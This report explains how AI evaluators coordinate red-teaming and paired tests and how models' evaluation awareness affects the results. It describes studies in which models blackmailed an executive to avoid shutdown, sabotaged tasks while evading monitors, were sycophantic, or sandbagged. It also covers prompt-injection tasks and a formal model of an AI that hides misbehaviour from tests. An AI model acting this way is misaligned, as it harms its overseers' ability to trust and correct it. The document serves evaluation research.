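*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an invented example of a red-teaming campaign that produces a harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The campaign is nine times as likely to find nothing if the system is safe, so evaluators who started with a 50% estimate that it is safe should raise this to 90% if the campaign finds nothing. If an independent second campaign with the same rates also finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe become 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. But if the second team uses the same method and would always get the same result as the first, the estimate should stay at 90%.

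A team with a high success rate can still provide little evidence about whether a system is safe. If a team produces harmful outputs from 90% of unsafe systems but also from 85% of safe ones, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe system. Even five independent campaigns of this kind would provide less evidence than one of the better kind. Kaur calculates that matching the better campaign would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful output from an unsafe system and half that chance from a safe one.

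These figures are calculated rather than measured from real teams. Evaluators could estimate the rates by testing each team's method on systems whose weaknesses they already know. Without this test, they cannot tell whether a second empty list is strong evidence or just repeats the first.

### How instructions change the results

Two teams may find different failures because their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some were just requests for bad behaviour, while others named a particular risk, defined harm or included complete examples of attacks.

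To measure the effect of these differences, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them. The new versions covered three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the type, the next specified loss of life, and the most specific also named a poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attack prompts for each set and used them on five models. Another model judged the responses, and about 20,800 of the 22,500 attacks gave usable results. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

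| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The gap for examples is the largest, but it is also among the least certain. Whether a set had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original exercises it came from, so other features of those exercises may explain part of the gap. The researchers controlled the level of detail directly, and its effect depended on the subject. For physical harm, attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions but about 5% of the time with the more specific ones, apparently because naming something dangerous triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked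 best across the five models.

Feffer and colleagues also found that changing the type of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A reader who compares two teams' reports on two models could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference between the models.

The attackers were AI systems, so the size of the effect may differ for people. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failures they revealed. An attacker could reach a 20% success rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. The study therefore gives good evidence that instructions affect a team's score, but only indirect evidence that a second team with different instructions would find failures the first team missed.

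### Testing in different ways

The ARIA 0.1 pilot varied the type of testing. NIST studied applications for three tasks: planning trips, discussing television series without giving away the plot, and planning meals. In *model testing*, the application received a fixed list of prompts. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, and field testers used it as ordinary customers would. NIST gave these scores to one example application for each task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

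| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different type of testing gave each application its highest score. NIST's overall score for an application equals the highest of its three scores, so an evaluator who had run only the fixed prompts would have given the trip planner 0.72 instead of 2.88.

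Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The red-teaming and field-testing scores combine annotators' labels with the testers' own opinions, but a fixed list of prompts has no testers. On the annotators' labels alone, the television guide scores 3.75 for red-teaming and 3.58 for field testing, so red-teaming gives the highest score. The meal planner's 6.30 depends on only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs. The pilot shows that the choice of test can change a system's score considerably, but three examples are too few to show which type of testing finds the most.

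The three types also serve different purposes. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose using red-teaming to find failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. If red-teamers get the meal planner to suggest peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy and field testers never see this happen, both results can be right, since the failure may be uncommon.

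People and AI systems may also complement each other as evaluators. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI comments on research papers and found that they mostly flagged different paragraphs. This suggests that using a human reviewer alongside an AI reviewer could increase coverage, though a comment on a new paragraph is useful only if it is correct.

### Planning together without thinking alike

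Dividing the work prevents duplication, which helps most when the tests are on a list. Two teams that can each run 100 tests can cover a list of 200 by splitting it. If each team chose 100 at random, they would run only about 150 different tests.

An open-ended search is different, because running out of time is not the only reason a team misses a failure. Suppose each team has a blind spot covering a random fifth of the failures, which it would never find however long it searched. In each round of searching, it has a 50% chance of finding any of the others. The teams have two subjects to cover, and each has time for two rounds. If each takes one subject and searches it twice, it finds 60% of the failures there:

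0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

If both teams instead search each subject once, each finds 40% of the failures, and together they find 64%:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The difference grows with more time. Two teams that divide the subjects can never find more than 80% of the failures, while two teams that each search every subject could find 96%. But if both teams have the same blind spot, searching everything twice also finds 60%, and no more than 80% even with more time.

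Planning together can make teams' blind spots more alike. Teams that read the same examples of attacks may try similar ones, and teams that use the same AI judge will both miss whatever it fails to recognise. More generally, Chang and Zhang prove that if all the evaluators depend on the same incomplete information, adding more of them cannot reduce their errors below a certain level.

The teams still need to agree in advance on which parts of the system to test, what counts as a failure, and when two failures are the same, so that they can compare their lists. They do not need to share ideas for attacks or early results. They can search the same area separately, submit their lists, and estimate how many failures remain before exchanging findings and dividing up the rest of the work. They will duplicate some work this way, but they need the overlap to make the estimate.

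Sharing results too early can make the testing look more complete than it is. In the case with four failures in common, suppose the second team sees the first team's list and confirms eight more failures from it. The second team now has 28 failures, 12 in common with the first. The estimated total falls from 120 to 56, and the estimated number still unfound falls from 80 to 16, although the teams have found no new failures between them.

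## How evaluators have worked together

Evaluators can coordinate in four main ways:

- *Exchanging systems*: two companies test each other's AI systems, using the tests they built for their own.
- *Running a shared test at several sites*: every evaluator gives the same system the same probes, and they compare the scores.
- *Dividing the work*: each evaluator covers a different subject, language or setting.
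- *Acting on each other's findings during a test*: one evaluator's result decides what the other tries next, as in adaptive probing.

When several evaluators run the same test, they can see whether a result depends on who ran it. Dividing the work lets them test more in the same time, but nobody repeats anyone else's probes, so mistakes are harder to notice. When developers test each other's systems, each system faces tests that its own developer did not write. Evaluators who act on each other's findings can follow up a lead before the system changes.

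### One test at three sites

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a joint test by three government institutes. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The institutes wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, so it mattered less that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

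For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

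The 89.9% figure looks plausible by itself. Singapore's mistake became visible only because two other institutes had given the same questions to the same model. Here, paired probing exposed a fault in the test rather than in the system.

The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points. The institutes give margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5. If those are standard errors, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples and the UK apparently used others, which might explain the gap. Comparing the answers question by question would be a more sensitive check than comparing totals.

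On another benchmark, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK and Singapore institutes gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively. The US institute told the model to reason first and spent more time improving its prompt, and the model scored 82.7. The gap came from how much help the model received, not from a mistake that debugging could have fixed.

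### Ruling out differences in setup

Setup can matter even more in tests of agents. Suppose two evaluators give the same model the same interactive puzzles on the same day. The model solves 60% of them with the first evaluator's standard harness and 97% with the second evaluator's harness, which has features the developer designed to help the model keep track of its work.

The evaluators' scores for the same model now differ by 37 percentage points. Both scores can be correct, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model was silently updated or that one evaluator is incompetent. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, if the standard harness favours none of them. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with software that suits it.

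Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects such problems to grow. She told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that testing a system or a group of agents rather than a model introduces "a lot more sources of variance."

A difference in setup can also look like a difference in how a system treats people. Suppose the shop's assistant gives out vouchers more readily to the first evaluator's account than to the second's, for a reason that neither evaluator knows:

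| | Daniel gets a voucher | Laura gets a voucher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator's setup | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Second evaluator's setup | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

If the first evaluator sends all of Daniel's messages and the second sends all of Laura's, they will compare 60% with 30% and report a gap of 30 points, 20 of which come from the difference between their setups. If each evaluator sends both versions, each will find the correct gap of 10 points. They can also compare results for the same message to measure the 20-point difference between the setups.

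If the effect of the name depended on the setup, the table might instead show a gap of 10 points for the first evaluator and none for the second. Neither could have discovered this dependence alone. The evaluators could then change one part of the setup at a time until the gap appeared or disappeared.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests on each other's public models. They published separate reports on the same day in August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) present Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) presents its own.

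Each company also included its own models, so both reports cover the same six: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies tested the models through APIs and relaxed some filters outside their models that would have interfered, so the results describe the models rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an AI auditor, a version of Claude that played the user and invented unusual situations. The average scores for each behaviour came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, and tested whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitoring model detecting it.

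Bowman and colleagues found no severely misaligned models, but all six behaved in concerning ways in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. On most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better.

OpenAI tested the models in four areas. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

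### Reading the two reports together

The reports seem to conflict on which company's models refuse too much. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models refused more.

The companies' results probably differed because they tested different kinds of refusal. Anthropic's auditor made requests that sounded dangerous, and the judge looked for refusals where the real risk was small. OpenAI asked difficult factual questions without letting the models search the web, so a refusal could mean that the model was unsure. A model can be cautious about requests that sound dangerous but still answer questions when it is unsure, or the reverse. This is evidence that "refuses too much" is not a single trait, but the tests differ in too many ways to show which difference explains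 the results.

The two companies also sometimes configured the models differently. OpenAI usually tested the Claude models with reasoning turned on, whereas Anthropic turned it off for its auditor's conversations. This can change the results. In OpenAI's scheming tests, for example, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

Both companies also used some tests that were harder for their own models than for the other company's. Anthropic wrote its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well on it, but red-teamers who worked on Claude might have found different weaknesses. An exchange therefore gives stronger evidence when it finds a failure in the other company's model than when it finds none.

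Anthropic's harness, in turn, caused problems for OpenAI's models. It was a text-only system built for Claude, in which models had to write tool requests between special tags. OpenAI's models normally make these requests through a dedicated API feature. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, they claimed to use a tool but ended their turn without doing so.

An evaluator who didn't know about the harness might have mistaken these errors for dishonesty, since the model said it was doing things it did not do. Bowman and colleagues think the errors complicate the more complex tests, such as those for deception, but do not substantially change the findings on misuse or sycophancy. This seems reasonable, since a model can be sycophantic without using tools.

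The sabotage test used each company's normal tool feature, but the harness discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how well the models could work in that harness.

Two of Anthropic's methods also gave different results for o3. It often did as well as the Claude models or better in the conversations that began from 250 prepared instructions, but it showed no such advantage when a second AI auditor chose its own topics and ran 50 investigations of each model. Evaluators within one company can therefore get different results, and comparing two companies' totals will not reveal those differences.

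### What the exchange cost

Anthropic was glad to have taken part but expects close coordination to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio." Bowman and colleagues say this coordination takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in models the evaluators do not know well. They think publishing tests for anyone to use is easier to scale.

OpenAI called the tests "overall straightforward to run," but wanted more standard tools for future rounds. Besides running them, the companies had to agree on access, relax filters and exchange results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. Publishing the tests would avoid much of this coordination, but developers could then train on them, and outsiders would still need someone to relax the filters.

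OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed another round. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described reported negotiations over a legally binding agreement, not yet completed, to test each other's commercial models. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, each side would get API access and agree not to retain data from the testing.

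That last condition could make joint testing harder, depending on what it covers. The three government institutes found the cause of their different maths scores by exchanging logs. If evaluators had to delete their transcripts, they would be less likely to find such a mistake later.

A company can also test its rivals' models without an exchange. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is simpler than an exchange, but it provides only one evaluator's view.

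### Dividing the work between institutes

The US and UK institutes had a formal agreement to cooperate and had already begun testing models jointly, according to UK AISI. They had a limited period to examine OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary." The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

This division suits a short period of access, but a mistake like Singapore's could go unnoticed if only one team runs a test.

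In February 2025, the international network divided its second exercise by language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, in which an AI judge and human reviewers both assessed the answers.

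The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was its largest so far and moved from testing conversations to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the exercise's two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

In the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third kind, a careless agent could cause harm by accident, for example when asked to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

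Singapore ran the main tests on two agents, a larger one with private weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). The other institutes translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in their own languages. Depending on the language, Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and Model B passed 14% to 35%.

Each language mostly had its own annotators, so differences between languages could also come from differences between annotators. Seah and colleagues found that some annotators chose pass or fail in unclear cases, while others preferred to mark them as impossible to assess. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by all the tasks, so an annotator who marked eight borderline passes as impossible to assess would lower a language's pass rate by five points. Three institutes checked Singapore's annotations in English. If every institute had also annotated the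 same English sample, they could have measured how much stricter one group was than another.

Low capability can also look like safety. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thinks the model was less able to follow the malicious instructions in Farsi, partly because its tools failed more often, and doubts that it was more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

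The researchers ran each combination of model and language only once, so they advise against relying on small differences. A gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

### Disagreement between judges and people

Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour. The organisers kept these verdicts out of the main annotation sheet, because participants in the previous exercise had worried that seeing them would influence the human annotators. The judges disagreed with people about whether an agent had passed at the following rates:

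| | Lowest language | Average | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 15% | about 23% | 36% |
| Model D | 23% | about 28% | 41% |

The averages come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the project. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people. One task was to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

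A lenient judge is less of a problem for paired probes when it is equally lenient on both sides, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the error. Here, the error depended on the language. Suppose people would pass an agent on 35% of tasks in each of two languages, and every disagreement comes from the judge passing something that people would fail. If the judge disagreed with people on 15% of tasks in one language and 36% in the other, it would report pass rates of 50% and 71%, and the 21-point gap would come entirely from its errors. This is an extreme case, but it shows why evaluators should check a shared judge separately for each condition they compare.

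A second judge helps only a little. When the two judges disagree, people know which cases to review. But both judges can be too lenient, and averaging their verdicts would not correct that.

### A shared baseline in cybersecurity

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F. The agents had to solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. Forty of the puzzles came from Cybench, a difficult collection, and 79 came from Intercode, an easier one.

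All three sites used the same baseline, which specified a randomness setting (*temperature*) of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then divided the remaining work, with each site changing different settings, generally one at a time. If the sites' baseline results match, evaluators have good reason to attribute a later difference to the changed setting rather than the site. The main results compare settings, not sites, so they do not show how closely the baseline results matched.

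Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes. Across all the runs, neither rewording the instructions nor removing one tool had a statistically significant effect. When the sites removed the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents often started Python another way.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because other settings already limited how varied its output could be. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models. Sharing the data from each run lets readers catch this kind of error.

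The results also varied a lot between attempts. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Two sites with identical setups could easily have got different results if each had tried every puzzle only once. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

Some puzzles were faulty. In one, the instructions were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the real file was encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every site that uses the puzzle gets the same wrong file name, so comparing results between sites would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to read the transcripts, or another evaluator has to test the same skill with different puzzles.

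### Which features the exercises had

All six exercises were coordinated, but they differed in the other three features of coordinated paired probing:

| Exercise | Form of coordination | Paired | Complementary | Timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three institutes, November 2024 | Shared test | Across sites | Slightly | Same two months |
| US and UK tests of o1, 2024 | Divided work | Not reported | Yes | Same access period |
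| Ten languages, February 2025 | Divided work | Across languages | Yes | Not reported |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Divided work | Across languages | Yes | Not reported |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Shared test, then divided work | Against a baseline | Yes | Not reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Exchanged systems | Across models | In effect | Same few weeks |

Timing is the weakest feature of all these collaborations. The evaluators worked during the same period of weeks or months, but the published accounts do not describe a plan for when each probe should run. This matters more for models that evaluators reach through a company's API than for open-weight models, since evaluators can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model.

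None of the accounts describes evaluators choosing their next probe based on what another evaluator had just found in the system. The three institutes came closest in 2024, but they used each other's results to fix the test, not to choose probes. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results only before publication. The evidence for this form of coordination therefore comes mainly from statistical theory and audits by a single evaluator. Evaluators who act on each other's findings lose some independence, which makes overlap between their findings harder to interpret.

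### The network's guidance

The network has started publishing guidance based on its experience. In February 2026, it published a preliminary list of agreed practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network released its first full best-practice document in July, at a meeting in Seoul.

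*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always score outputs with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the question they are asking. Identical prompts are appropriate for some comparisons, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

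In the network's 2024 exercise, the maths scores differed partly because the institutes' software extracted answers differently, which was a fault. The reading scores differed because the institutes chose different prompts, which was a legitimate way to study the effect of prompting.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and whether safeguards were on. They should write down their plan before collecting data, start with small runs and improve their prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. The guidance suggests comparing early results with published ones, since a provider may be running a faulty or compressed copy of a model.

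The document mostly covers automated tests of capability. It explicitly excludes red-teaming, agents and propensities, which include most of the behaviour that paired probes are useful for studying. Its advice on records and scoring applies equally to the shop's assistant, but the document does not cover how to match two messages or isolate two copies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans to address agents next.

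Evaluators also have to decide what to publish. UK AISI describes a proposal from the Canadian institute to be as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous details and successful attacks. For paired probes, this could mean publishing how the evaluators matched the messages without publishing every message.

### A protocol for two evaluators

The protocol below draws on these six exercises and the research on matched pairs, isolation, timing and overlap. None of the exercises followed all of it, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works as a whole. The example is again the shop's assistant, which may treat Daniel and Laura differently.

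1. Write down the question and a prediction. For example, a customer's first name should not affect whether they get a voucher. Agree how large a difference would matter and what could justify one.

2. Specify the system. Record whether the test uses the shop's website or an API, which model version is running if this is known, what the assistant can remember and which safeguards are on. Note any part of the setup that the two evaluators cannot make identical.

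3. Decide what each probe is for. Both evaluators should send both versions of every matched pair, using separate copies or accounts. They can divide the complementary probes by subject, but should leave at least one subject that both search independently if they want to estimate how many failures remain.

4. Agree how to score the answers. Write examples of clear and borderline cases, and decide how to count an answer that nobody can classify. Both evaluators should score the same sample without seeing each other's scores or knowing which name the customer used. If they use an AI judge, they should check it against people for each version of the message.

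5. Fix the number of probes, the statistical test and the rule for stopping. Save a dated copy of the plan where neither evaluator can change it alone.

6. Compare the setups before looking for an effect. Both evaluators send the same neutral messages and compare the results. Detecting a difference between voucher rates of 50% and 40% would take about 390 messages from each evaluator for an 80% chance of success, or fewer if the answers to the same message tend to agree. If the results differ, the evaluators exchange logs and look for the cause. They should not reuse these messages in the main test.

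7. Check that the copies are isolated. Plant a different invented detail in each conversation and look for it in the others. Use new accounts wherever the assistant might have saved notes.

8. Run each matched pair as close to the same time as possible. Choose at random which evaluator sends which version first, then swap the versions using new accounts. Repeat enough messages to measure ordinary variation, and run a cheap check for model updates before, during and after the test.

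9. Keep the findings separate until both evaluators have finished. Each submits a complete list, including probes that found nothing. They then count the failures in common before discussing them.

10. Analyse the setups first and the names second. Compare the same message across the two evaluators, then compare Daniel with Laura within each evaluator's results. If the gap appears in only one setup, report this instead of averaging it away.

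11. Follow up the surprises together. One evaluator can now choose probes because of what the other found. Any idea that comes from the first results needs a new set of pairs to test it.

12. Exchange a sample of the tests. Each evaluator reruns some of the other's probes with their own software. This can catch mistakes in the software, but someone should also read the transcripts for mistakes in the probes themselves.

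13. Publish both evaluators' results, the settings, the original plan and any changes to it. Explain disagreements that remain, and withhold only details that would help someone cause harm or spoil a future test.

Thirteen steps are too many for a small test. Two evaluators with one afternoon should at least write down the question, compare their setups on the same messages, and each send both versions. If they have time for only one of these, comparing the setups is probably best, because a faulty setup can make every later comparison misleading.

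## Who knows about the test

Evaluators have to decide who may know about a test as well as how to run it. They can keep it from the model, from the developer, from each other or from the public. Each kind of secrecy prevents a different error and has its own cost:

| Who doesn't know | Error that secrecy prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It recognises a test and behaves differently | Realistic tests are expensive and hard to build |
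| The developer | It prepares a special version or treats the evaluators' accounts differently | Less access, and a risk of suspension or legal action |
| The other evaluator | One evaluator's expectations or findings influence the other's | Duplicated work, and mistakes that surface late |
| The public | Developers train on the questions, or attackers learn from them | Outsiders cannot check the method |

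These choices are largely separate. A developer may help design a test that its model doesn't recognise, and two evaluators can hide their results from each other for a month and then publish everything.

### Hiding the test from the model

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Such a model may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real customer, or it may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging).

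Matched pairs solve only part of this problem. If Laura's message looks artificial and Daniel's doesn't, the evaluators might mistake a reaction to being tested for a reaction to the name. They can prevent this by making the messages equally realistic. But if the shop's assistant recognises both messages as a test and treats everyone equally during tests, the two answers will match even if it treats real customers unequally.

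*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* uses a formal model to show what evaluators gain when an AI cannot recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that gets nothing if the company decides not to release it. In a simplified version, the AI gains in proportion to how often it misbehaves after release, and the company rejects it if it misbehaves in any of nine tests. An AI that cannot tell tests from real use has to misbehave at the same rate p in both, so its expected gain is proportional to:

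p × (1 − p)⁹

This is highest when p is 10%. The company then has a 61% chance of catching the AI (1 − 0.9⁹), and an AI that gets through still behaves well 90% of the time. With 99 tests, the AI's best rate of misbehaviour falls to 1%, although the chance of catching it rises only to 63%. An AI that recognises every test can behave perfectly in all of them and misbehave freely afterwards.

The result depends on the AI planning ahead and the company noticing every failure. A model that misbehaves because it is confused won't adjust its behaviour to the number of tests.

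One way to hide a test is to simulate the model's surroundings. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) did this to reproduce four steps of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An auditing model invented a scenario and gave the target model a task. Whenever the target used a tool, the auditor made up the tool's response without telling the target. A third model judged whether the target had misbehaved. The method produced the misbehaviour in all four steps, though some steps took many more attempts than others. Simulation let the evaluators search for dangerous behaviour without giving an agent access to a real company's systems, but it hides the test only while the invented responses are convincing.

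### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether they think an interaction is a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. The score was how often a model rated an example from a test as more likely to be a test than an example from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human participants scored 0.92.

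Asking the question may itself make the model suspicious. To avoid contaminating the test, evaluators can clone the finished conversation and ask only the clone.

They can also look for unprompted remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning, or examine its internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared these two measures in six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. To find an internal signal, they used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The difference in activations gave them a direction that should separate tests from ordinary use. At each model's best layer, this signal distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7 on the scale Needham and colleagues used.

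The models rarely put this recognition into words. Another model, GPT-5.4, read 3,000 replies from each of the six and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Explicit awareness appeared in 0.2% or less. The replies that mentioned a test were mostly not those with the strongest internal signal. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than a random direction would give.

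The internal signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and real conversations. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often, so it has some connection to what they write. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat a model's failure to mention a test as proof that it didn't notice one.

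Changing the signal can also show how awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report it published with the model, describes a test in which the model misbehaved 0% of the time normally and about 8% of the time when researchers suppressed an internal signal for evaluation awareness. This is better evidence than a remark in the model's reasoning, because the researchers chose when to change the signal. But the change may also affect the model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could damage a model's output, and one model sometimes returned nothing.

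By 2026, an outside evaluator had declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable, according to an Anthropic account cited by Heidari and colleagues. They expect the problem to continue, since awareness of being tested appears to increase with model size.

A single rate of test awareness can also mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes the ways a model may interpret a test, and links seeing it as a capabilities test with complying with the request. A model that interprets a dangerous question as a test of its chemistry knowledge might answer it, even though it would refuse the same question from a customer. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

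### When the model says the scenario is real

For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in fictional companies where they could harm their employer. In one scenario, a model that handles email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

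The runs match closely, since the model and the scenario were the same. But each run's group depended on what the model wrote, not on assignment by the researchers, and whatever led the model to write "this is real" may also have made blackmail more likely.

Suppose the model reasons carefully in half of 100 runs and hastily in the other half. Careful runs usually spot the test and lead to blackmail 10% of the time. Hasty runs usually miss the test and lead to blackmail 60% of the time. In this example, the model's opinion about the test has no effect on its behaviour:

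| | Says it is a test | Of these, blackmail | Says it is real | Of these, blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful runs | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Hasty runs | 10 | 6 | 40 | 24 |
| All runs | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |

The gap is 30 percentage points, and all of it comes from how carefully the model reasoned. Causation could also run the other way, if a model already inclined to blackmail someone finds reasons to treat the situation as real. A model also may not believe what it writes about a test.

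The remedy is for evaluators to control whether a model is told it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reran an experiment with a note at the start of every prompt stating that it was part of a test of the model's behaviour. The note reduced the bias and increased explicit mentions of testing in almost all the models. The researchers also split the original runs by whether the models had mentioned a test, as Lynch and colleagues did, and again found less bias in the runs that had.

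Because the researchers added the note themselves, differences in how carefully the model reasoned cannot explain its effect. But the note does more than change the model's belief. The model may also read it as a hint to behave well, and that hint is stronger than the vague suspicion an odd detail might cause. The experiment shows that telling a model about a test can change the result, but it doesn't establish how much of the 48.6-point gap in the blackmail runs came from the model's belief.

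The shop's evaluators could run a similar check by including the note with only some of their matched pairs. If the gap between Daniel and Laura shrinks when the note is present, they should be less confident in any test that the assistant might have recognised. If the gap stays the same, the assistant may not change its behaviour when tested, or it may have recognised the test even without the note.

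### The reckless twin

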